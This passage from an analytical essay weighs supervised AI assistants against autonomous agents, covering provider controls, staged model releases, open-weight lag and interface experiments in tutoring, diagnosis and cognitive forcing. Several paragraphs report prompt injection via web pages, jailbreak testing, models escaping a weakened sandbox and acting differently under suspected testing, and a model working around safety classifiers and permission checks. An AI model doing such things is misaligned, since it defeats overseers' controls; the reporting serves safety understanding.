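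Administrators therefore had about three and a half weeks to decide for everyone in their organisation. If few of them turned the feature off, they may have wanted it or may never have looked, and only the second would be evidence that defaults influence choices. A company could tell the two apart by switching the feature on for a random half of its customers and off for the rest, then comparing how many in each group had it on some months later.

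Setting up an alternative also takes effort, although less than it used to. Few users need to build a harness, because one good programmer can write one for everyone else to download. But installing and running it can still be difficult. A commenter on Herd's article who had looked through Auto-GPT's GitHub page thought the vast majority of users were getting stuck on technical details. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the program was far too dangerous for anyone who didn't know how to run a command line.

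The difficulty of installing OpenClaw is falling faster than the danger of running it. Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, is quicker to install, but its sandbox for untrusted code is still off by default.

The limited product may also hold work that the user would lose by leaving. A researcher with 200 accepted claims in her assistant, each linked to its source, would have to move them or start again. This keeps existing users but doesn't influence someone choosing a tool for the first time.

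Users' preferences matter less when a buyer or government requires the limit. A hospital that controls its computers can require staff to use the assistant and block other programs. In March 2026 the Chinese government moved to restrict OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks because of the risk of leaked or deleted data, while several local governments were offering to help build an industry around it. Such rules apply only where the buyer or government has control. An employer can also push staff towards agents, as the software company did when it told its engineers to double their output.

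Limits are most likely to hold when they protect the user. Someone who pays for a language tutor that withholds answers wants to learn, so she would gain nothing by having an agent built on the same model do her exercises. In February 2026 Jack Luo, a computer science student, said that he had set up his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and later found that it had made him a dating profile and was screening matches. He would presumably have welcomed a rule that it ask first. Claude Duet, an assistant that Anthropic began testing in October, asks before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes data, and most users have little reason to want it to stop asking.

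Even so, the tutor's student may want the answers the night before an exam, and she can easily get them from a chatbot instead, so the limit works only while she chooses to keep to it. When a limit protects somebody else, such as the target of a fraud, the person who has to accept it has a reason not to.

### Why others leave

Limits built into a product won't stop a determined user, who can go elsewhere. In April 2023 somebody ran Auto-GPT with the goal of destroying humanity and called it ChaosGPT. It failed because the model was weak. An assistant that refused to act alone would have made no difference, because this person wanted an autonomous agent.

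Running an agent loop can also be cheap. The GPT-4.1 runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost $74 in the cheaper harness, or about 45 cents a question. An agent that works all day costs far more, as the Forrester analyst found. Price therefore discourages heavy users of agents more than people who want one report written.

For most people, though, the alternative to a limited assistant is another company's finished product, which they can use without writing or installing anything. The medical researcher can open a chatbot and choose its "deep research" mode. The wrapper argument is mainly about people who can program, so it understates how easily others can avoid the limits.

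Competition also makes it hard for a company to keep a limit that its customers dislike. When Anthropic raised the price of running OpenClaw on Claude, OpenAI and several Chinese providers continued to support it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February 2026, but by May the company was testing its own desktop program based on OpenClaw. Users can also keep a harness and change the model it runs on. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* describes developers running Anthropic's coding agent on cheaper models, including OpenAI's, to save money.

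The more time a limit takes from users, the more a rival without it will attract them. In the earlier example of a 60-minute job with a 10-minute check, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would save the researcher only two minutes a job compared with her assistant, or 20 minutes a week if she does ten. She might not bother to switch. At a 99% success rate, the agent would save her more than two hours a week. A limit that users hardly notice this year may therefore start to drive them away once one or two better models come out, even if nobody changes the product.

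When checking an agent's work takes nearly as long as doing the job, limiting what the agent can do alone slows down only the users who would have skipped the check.

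## What model providers expose and what they withhold

Every wrapper around a closed model sends its requests through the provider's API, so a provider can impose limits that a product builder can't. If the provider stops answering a certain kind of request, every product built on that model loses those answers the same day.

The provider also sells its own products, which affects the limits it is willing to set. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Anthropic’s Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*, Jiang, who co-leads Anthropic's developer platform, says the company tries to give outside builders and its own teams the same building blocks. Under that policy, a limit on outside agents would also apply to Claude Code.

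### Controls at the API

Tool calling lets a builder send the model a list of functions, such as a literature search, and get back a reply that names one to run. If providers removed it, the assistant's builder could write ordinary code to fetch papers whenever the researcher clicks a button. Agents would be affected more, but their builders could work around the loss. Auto-GPT ran before OpenAI added tool calling to its API in June 2023, by telling GPT-4 to write each command in a fixed text format that the program could read.

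Smaller restrictions can affect assistants more than agents. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests that force the model to use a particular tool. An assistant might force a tool to get every claim back in the same format, whereas an agent normally leaves the choice of tool to the model.

With computer use, the harness sends the model a screenshot and the model outputs clicks and keystrokes. Most people can do their own clicking, so limiting this ability mainly affects agents. Providers released it in stages. Anthropic opened it to developers as a public beta in October 2024, warned that it was experimental, and advised them to start with low-risk tasks. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own browser, at first only to US users on its $200-a-month plan. Operator handed control back to the user for logins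 and asked for approval before purchases. That March, OpenAI gave selected developers access to the underlying model through the API. In August 2025 Anthropic tested a browser extension with only 1,000 subscribers, because text hidden in a web page could hijack the agent. These stages lasted months, and computer use is now an ordinary feature of the leading models.

For long-running work, Anthropic sells Claude Managed Agents, which supplies sandboxes, saved sessions and a ready-made harness. Withdrawing it would make agents more expensive to build and hardly affect assistants. But Lesse recalls that about a year earlier the platform was basically an API that kept no record between requests. Developers still built long-running agents on it by storing the history themselves and resending it each time. To cap the length of a run for everyone, a provider would have to recognise which separate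 requests belong to one task. Anthropic has some of the means to do this. When it announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

Rate limits, which cap how much an account can use in a given period, come closest to separating people from agents. Suppose an agent sends a request every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, while a researcher clicking through claims sends 200. A cap of 500 a day would never affect her but would stop the agent after 83 minutes. However, a builder's account combines the requests of all its users. An assistant with 1,000 customers like her sends 200,000 requests a day, about as many as 23 agents. The provider can't easily tell that assistant's traffic from the agents' unless it makes builders identify each user.

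Prices currently favour long runs. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, but TecAdmin lists a price of $0.20 per million for input that the provider has recently processed and stored. For an agent, resending 200,000 tokens of history 100 times would cost $160 at the full price and about $4 at the stored price, excluding storage and any new tokens. An assistant that handles short, unrelated questions saves much less.

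Providers also decide how much of a model's reasoning users can read. OpenAI has shown only a summary since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Its stated reasons were user experience, competitive advantage and its own wish to monitor the raw text. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for a person to check how the model reached an answer. An agent loses little, because OpenAI's API can carry the hidden reasoning from one step to the next, as in the ARC-AGI-3 tests, though the person supervising the agent loses a way to see what went wrong.

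Identity checks determine who may use an ability, but not how they use it. A verified security company can run an agent overnight, while an unverified programmer who supervises the model can't get the same help with even one question. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that from 20 November OpenAI would extend such checks to outside services that give their users direct access to its models.

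Among model providers' controls, usage rules once came closest to requiring human involvement. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected developers in June 2020, reviewed their applications before launch, and urged them to have people check the model's outputs before using them. It dropped the review on 1 March 2023, saying that its automated monitoring had improved. Auto-GPT, an autonomous agent, appeared four weeks later. The old rules might not have stopped it, because the review covered applications that companies launched for customers, while each user ran Auto-GPT with their own account.

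OpenAI's business terms now make the customer responsible for checking outputs, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". Its consumer terms provide for agents that act alone. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks changes to such documents, people who deploy autonomous agents must set limits on them, monitor them and accept liability for their transactions.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

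In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of organisations that defend important systems. On 9 June it released a model of the same class under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for cyber defenders and infrastructure companies.

Fable's safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that examine requests. If they flag a request as concerning cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the substitution works because Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that more than 95%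 of early Fable sessions involved no substitution.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next pair, released on 1 September, describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but it blocks riskier work. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will also stop some harmless requests. Vetted biologists can use Mythos 5.1 with the biology safeguards relaxed, and Anthropic planned the same arrangement for cybersecurity.

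The two models share the abilities that agents need most. The System Card lists computer use and long projects among the largest gains over the previous pair. Amazon Web Services (2026) sells Fable 5.1, the publicly available version, for work that takes hours.

Claude Security, a product for Anthropic's corporate customers, is a third route to Mythos 5.1. It uses the model to scan customers' code and suggest patches for people to review. Customers outside the vetting programmes can use Mythos 5.1 only through Claude Security. Because Anthropic controls both the model and the product, these customers can't call the model directly. This is the clearest case of a provider using a product to decide how people use a capability, though customers could still approve every patch without reading it.

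OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. OpenAI judged that, with suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Most customers would get Astra with stricter safeguards, while access for advanced security work would go first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

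Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. Approved customers must still follow the ordinary rules. Under its earlier trusted-access scheme for security work, OpenAI still banned malware, data theft and unauthorised testing.

### What has changed since October

Both companies have since widened access. On 5 November OpenAI released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a separate model trained to find and fix security flaws while staying within the limits its user sets. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that it went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised attacks on a client's own systems. On the same day OpenAI gave all Daybreak Red customers the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

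On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as one underlying model, with a lower price and larger verification programmes. In early testing, Fable 5.2 triggered about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with reductions of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's own assessment is that the safeguards are as strong as before.

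Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research, and Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the previous fallback, now handles those requests. A biologist who checks every sentence may therefore get a weaker model than an accountant whose agent runs unattended. Whether a review of vitamin D trials counts as biology research depends on how the classifiers treat clinical evidence.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November for professional use and for developers to build into their own products. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a version of Sol for everyday conversation began to appear in ChatGPT six days later, so agent builders got access first, at least in this release.

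Other models have stayed inside the companies. Exame, citing Axios, reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think some unreleased models may never reach the public because they are harder to control. Keeping future frontier models inside the laboratories was under discussion, but neither company had adopted the idea. OpenAI had already postponed GPT-6.1 Astra for more time to meet its safety criteria. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies called for stricter rules and cited their own decisions to pause testing and releases.

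### Why providers hold things back

Both companies give misuse as their main reason. Anthropic argues that a model that does better than an internet search could give criminals help they can't get elsewhere, and that the same question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. OpenAI also designed its extra safety work on Astra partly to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions on its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

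Governments have sometimes limited who can use a model. In June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days after their launch, to comply with a Trump administration order barring foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies to use Mythos 5. At the administration's request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved. OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

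Companies have commercial reasons both to restrict access to their models and to grant it. Blocking distillation protects a company's lead as well as preventing the spread of models without safeguards. At launch, Anthropic also planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra for it until there was enough computing capacity. Fortune describes sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue for OpenAI, so approved defenders are also valuable customers.

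The commercial case for agents is even stronger. Jiang says that Anthropic tends to enter "token hungry" industries, where finishing one piece of work makes the customer want to do more. An agent working for hours uses many more tokens than a person asking questions. She also says that Claude Design, a design tool, slightly discourages hand editing so that people leave more of the work to the model. Anthropic could have used the same model in a tool that encourages hand editing.

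### Limits by subject and limits on autonomy

No major provider appears to have offered the public a leading model for assisted work while withholding its ability to work unattended. When Anthropic announced Fable 5, it promoted that ability, claiming that the model could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude model and that its lead grew with the length and complexity of the task. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2, which anyone can pay to use, coordinating more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system.

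The staged release of computer use was a partial exception, since it delayed an ability that mostly helps agents. Astra's monitoring is another. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. If they pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops.

OpenAI warns that the monitor may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. This gives supervised work a small advantage, because someone is there to restart it. But OpenAI considers unnecessary interruptions a fault and plans to reduce them.

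Providers limit subjects more often than autonomous use, partly because the subject is usually clear from the request. A classifier can recognise an instruction to write an exploit, but a request to extract the main claim from a paper looks the same whether a researcher clicked a button or a loop sent it. The provider could look for long series of tool results without a user message, but a harness can insert a message that says "continue". In ChatGPT or Claude Code, the provider also runs the interface and can require a real click. This is why OpenAI can offer a review in its own products but only a full stop elsewhere.

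A provider could combine the controls it already has, for example by giving each verified person enough requests for supervised work and requiring a licence for more. This would restrict teams that use an assistant heavily, and criminals with many stolen identities could evade it. Still, it would make large-scale unattended work harder without making the model less capable. But it would reduce the provider's sales of its most profitable kind of work, and customers could move to a competitor.

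So far the companies have preferred to train restraint into agents. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Help Net Security reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the 5.2 models' output than in that of any other recent Claude model, so they may behave differently in real use. If the improvement is real, it makes agents safer but also removes one reason to keep a person involved.

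### How well the limits hold

Limits on particular subjects work fairly well against ordinary attempts. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on hacking tasks with the safeguards set to block, the model made no progress, but nobody in that test was trying to evade them. Outside testers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

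On OpenAI's set of jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of getting the model to comply at least once. OpenAI adds classifiers and account monitoring to reduce that chance, and applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky.

The model can also get round limits while working for a legitimate user. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and in very rare cases starting other agents with those checks turned off. The model apparently did this to finish its assigned task. It happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, but an agent that works for days produces a great many outputs.

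Safeguards also hinder the people they are meant to help. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports security researchers' complaints that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models limit how long providers can withhold a capability, because they follow closed models within months and nobody can recall them after release. Epoch AI estimates that they trail the best closed models by about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months for cybersecurity tasks. If the Institute's range applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched its cyber ability between August and November 2026. However, its strengths may be harder to copy than average, and benchmarks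 can understate the lag if developers train for them.

A lag of a few months still leaves the provider's customers ahead. If general capability doubles every six months, a model four months behind is about 63% as capable as the best one, and a model seven months behind about 45%. That advantage could last indefinitely and would help defenders who have access to the best models. But it would only briefly delay the spread of any particular dangerous ability, because an attacker needs just enough capability to get into a system.

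If the closed providers together decided to sell assistance and withhold unattended work, agents as capable as today's best could be running on open-weight models about four months later. The delay might be longer if blocking distillation slowed open-weight developers, or shorter if companies that wanted agents paid for their development. One provider acting alone would cause even less delay, because its customers could switch to another closed model the same day.

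## Interface designs that strengthen or weaken a user's judgement

A product builder can give an assistant's users more help in making good decisions. This raises h in the formula for the balance between assistants and agents, whereas providers' controls lower a by holding agents back. The builder can do this without anyone else's cooperation. The best evidence on how much it helps comes from experiments in which everyone uses the same model and only the interface, or the instructions behind it, changes.

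### A plain chat window and a tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which looked similar and ran on the same model, GPT-4, but followed instructions written with teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only textbooks and notes. The AI sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the experiment.

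During practice, the GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the students without AI, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127% higher. On a later exam on the same material, taken without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the students who had never had AI. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as those students, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. A company that looked only at practice scores would have counted both products as successes.

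PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the students who used GPT Base often copied its answers, including wrong ones, without understanding them. They also misjudged how much they had learned, so the company wouldn't have found out about the problem from their opinions either.

*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a university's own AI tutor, points out that GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented a loss in what students could do alone but didn't produce a gain. Bastani and colleagues also changed two things at once by giving GPT Tutor both the teachers' input and the rule about hints. The teachers' input may explain much of the extra improvement during practice, and an agent solving the same problems could have used it too. The students kept their ability to solve problems without help, but that effect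 is of no use to an agent.

### Whether the doctor or the model goes first

In medicine, a disappointing result with an ordinary chat window led researchers to try a different design. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

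In one trial, physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt refined by the researchers, scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the physicians gained little because they wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations, and that its margin of error rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

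In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. They wrote a long set of instructions that made a custom version of GPT-4 follow a procedure, without retraining the model. The physician and the AI each analysed the case, and the program then produced a table of their agreements and disagreements, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The physician could discuss any of it before submitting a final answer.

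In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using their usual references, pasted those answers into the program, and then decided whether to revise them. The second group's first answers averaged 75% and served as the baseline.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual references only | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
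| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of working beat the baseline. The three-point gap between them could be due to chance, because the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to patients, the AI-first group scored about nine points higher.

Everett and colleagues argue that the improvement since the earlier trial came from the design, because the model alone scored about the same in both. This is fairly good evidence that a builder can help people a lot without a better model, but it isn't conclusive, because it compares two trials a year apart. Everett and colleagues report that 32% of the earlier participants were new to generative AI, compared with 8% of theirs. Physicians in the second group also looked at each case twice, which might have improved their answers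 even without AI.

An ordinary chat window can also be enough for some tasks. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians made treatment decisions rather than diagnoses, half of them using GPT-4 through ordinary ChatGPT. The GPT-4 group scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

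Everett and colleagues found that the order of work affected the model as well as the physician. When the physician answered first, the AI's list of diagnoses contained all three of hers in 48% of sampled cases. When the AI went first, the two lists overlapped completely in only 3%. The model had instructions to disregard the physician's answers but apparently didn't always follow them. Asking the physician to go first may therefore protect her independence but reduce the model's. A builder could avoid the problem by sending the model only the case and hiding its answer until the physician has written hers.

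Neither group did better than the AI alone. On these cases, the new design brought physicians up to roughly the level of the model, so an agent could have done about as well without them. However, the written cases favour the model because somebody had already interviewed and examined the patient and written up the results.

### Committing to an answer first

People over-rely on AI when they accept a wrong suggestion even though they would have done better alone. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to reduce this with cognitive forcing, a technique from medicine that interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision. Examples include a checklist and a rule that a doctor must explicitly rule out a second diagnosis.

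Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI gave advice, which was wrong for about a quarter of the meals. The three forcing designs required people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, with the option to change it afterwards, to click a button to see the suggestion, or to wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, and some had no AI.

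The figures below are for the first step, picking out the right ingredient to replace.

| Condition | Correct on all meals | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing recovered about half of the accuracy that people lost by following bad advice, but hardly changed their overall accuracy, so people who had to stop and think must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. By a rough calculation from these averages, they got 67% of the meals right in those cases, against 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than waiting.

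Users liked the forcing designs slightly less than the simpler ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the complexity of the forcing designs at 2.95, compared with 2.64 for the simpler designs. They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use them often, but those differences could be chance, and they still preferred forcing to having no AI. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a company that picked a design by customer ratings could easily end up with the one that left its customers most exposed to the AI's mistakes.

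The benefit also depended on the person. For meals the AI got wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the complete decision, which included choosing the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. Among the others, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. It also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. The literature-review assistant in the vitamin D example makes single claims easier to check than to work out, but not the conclusion that the trials as a whole show no effect.

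### How people use the same chat window

Builders can also learn from how people use an assistant without guidance. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

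The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six styles.

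| Style of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
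| Had the AI write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The last group started like the people who handed over everything, and differed only in asking follow-up questions. An interface could prompt users to ask such questions. But the groups were very small and people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so perhaps the more curious programmers would have done well anyway. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat does, because composing a question takes some thought, but they didn't test this.

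People also did worse on their own after using a newer model. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then removed it without warning. In their better-controlled second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, those who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who hadn't. The 61% of AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while the 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost as many as people without AI. The two groups chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in other ways, but their scores before the experiment were similar.

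In both the Turkish experiment and this one, hints left people about as capable as they would have been without AI. A better model may not improve learning much by itself. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 in how much students learned. It also found none between platforms or lengths of use, so its data may have been too coarse to show a difference.

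In contrast, one recent experiment found that access to AI helped students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI, including an ordinary ChatGPT account with GPT-4o, scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of the students who used AI used it as a tutor. Only 9% had it do the work for them, and their advantage in essay quality had disappeared a week later.

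Incentives may explain some of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their pay depended on how well they did. Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same whether or not they solved the problems, while Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and asked people to finish as fast as they could. People who want to learn may use a plain chat window well, and a guided interface probably matters most for those who would otherwise use AI as a shortcut to answers. A survey cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) found that 46% of college students in science and technology used AI that way, while 54% used it to support their own reasoning.

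### Better joint decisions and better unaided skill

A design can improve how well people perform with the AI, how well they later perform without it, or both. GPT Base improved performance with the AI but worsened later performance without it. The medical trial and the experiment with meals measured only performance with the AI, so they don't show whether physicians diagnose better on their own after arguing with an AI, or whether cognitive forcing teaches people about carbohydrates.

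A person with an assistant can compete with an agent today if the two perform well enough together, but whether she still adds anything when the next model arrives depends partly on the skill she has kept. Someone who has never learned to find errors in code can do little at a review point except approve what she sees. An assistant that hands her answers can keep her from learning this, and so strengthen the case for removing her. The meta-analysis of human–AI teams is consistent with this, since people helped more when they were better than the AI to begin with.

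The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes experts who lose a skill because they stop practising from beginners who never acquire it. Employers have more trouble noticing the second problem because they have no earlier performance for comparison. Experience may also protect people's skills. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

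Some designs may improve skills by making people think about feedback. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) followed students who practised therapy conversations with an AI for five weeks, and randomly varied what they did after each session. AI feedback followed by a general reflection did not change how useful students rated the session for learning, but AI feedback combined with reflection on individual lines of the conversation raised the rating by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale. However, students can misjudge how much they have learned, as those with GPT Base did.

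Keeping a skill isn't always worth the extra effort. An accountant who needs a formula once a year may reasonably want just the answer. The researcher who has to defend her review of vitamin D trials to colleagues has more reason to want an assistant that keeps her thinking.

### What the designs cost and what an agent could copy

An interface favours assistants only to the extent that its benefits don't carry over to an agent. The last column below is a judgement, since these experiments didn't test the designs with agents.

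| Design | Cost in speed and satisfaction | What an agent could use |
|---|---|---|
| Commit first | Time to form an unaided answer; users find it more complex | A second model could answer independently, but might make the same mistakes |
| Evidence before conclusion | Reading time, wasted if the evidence is as hard to judge as the problem | The links between claims and sources, but not the layout |
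| Hints before answers | Slow and annoying for someone who only wants the result | Nothing |
| Contrasting options | More to read before each decision | Most of it, since a harness can have a model generate and compare options |
| Friction where errors are costly | Delay, and irritation if it comes too often | Extra checks at risky steps, but not the pause for thought |

The extra time was modest where researchers measured it. In the medical trial, physicians took 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. After Everett and colleagues excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to about a minute and a half and was statistically significant. Satisfaction was high either way, with more than 90% of both groups saying they would use the tool in their daily work, but the physicians were volunteers and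 probably keener on AI than most.

Hints are the clearest example of a design that helps assistants but not agents. However, they raise h only if h includes what the user learns. If a company measures h by finished homework, hints lower it, because students take longer to get the answer and can use an ordinary chatbot instead. In the first pilot for the Trio experiment, 35% of the programmers who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. Hints therefore suit products whose buyers want users to learn, such as schools and employers who train beginners.

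*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes MAIKE, a chatbot that helps students improve essays without writing any of the text. It analyses the student's argument, picks a critical question, keeps a record of what the student understands and evaluates each revision. An essay-writing agent could analyse and evaluate its own drafts in the same way, and only the questions and the record of the student's understanding need a human user. The trial compares MAIKE with a control chatbot that has the same model, screens and buttons, so a difference between the groups would come from MAIKE's structure rather than the model.

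Interfaces can also guide the teacher instead of the learner. Tutor CoPilot, which *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* also discusses, makes suggestions to human tutors while they teach. Tutors who used it asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. The benefit depends on a human tutor acting on the suggestions.

Records from an interface can be used to train an agent, and they are more valuable for this when users give their own answer before seeing the AI's. The records then show an expert's initial judgement and whether she changed it afterwards, as well as which suggestions she accepted.

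Friction, of which an approval prompt is the simplest kind, also takes more of users' time per error avoided as models improve. In the meal experiment, the AI was wrong on 25% of meals, and forcing raised people's accuracy on those meals by 19 points. Overall, that is one extra correct answer in about 21 meals (0.25 × 0.19 ≈ 0.048). If a 30-second wait has that effect, users wait about ten minutes for each error avoided. With a model that is wrong 1% of the time, they would wait more than four hours. Neither figure counts the good advice people reject.

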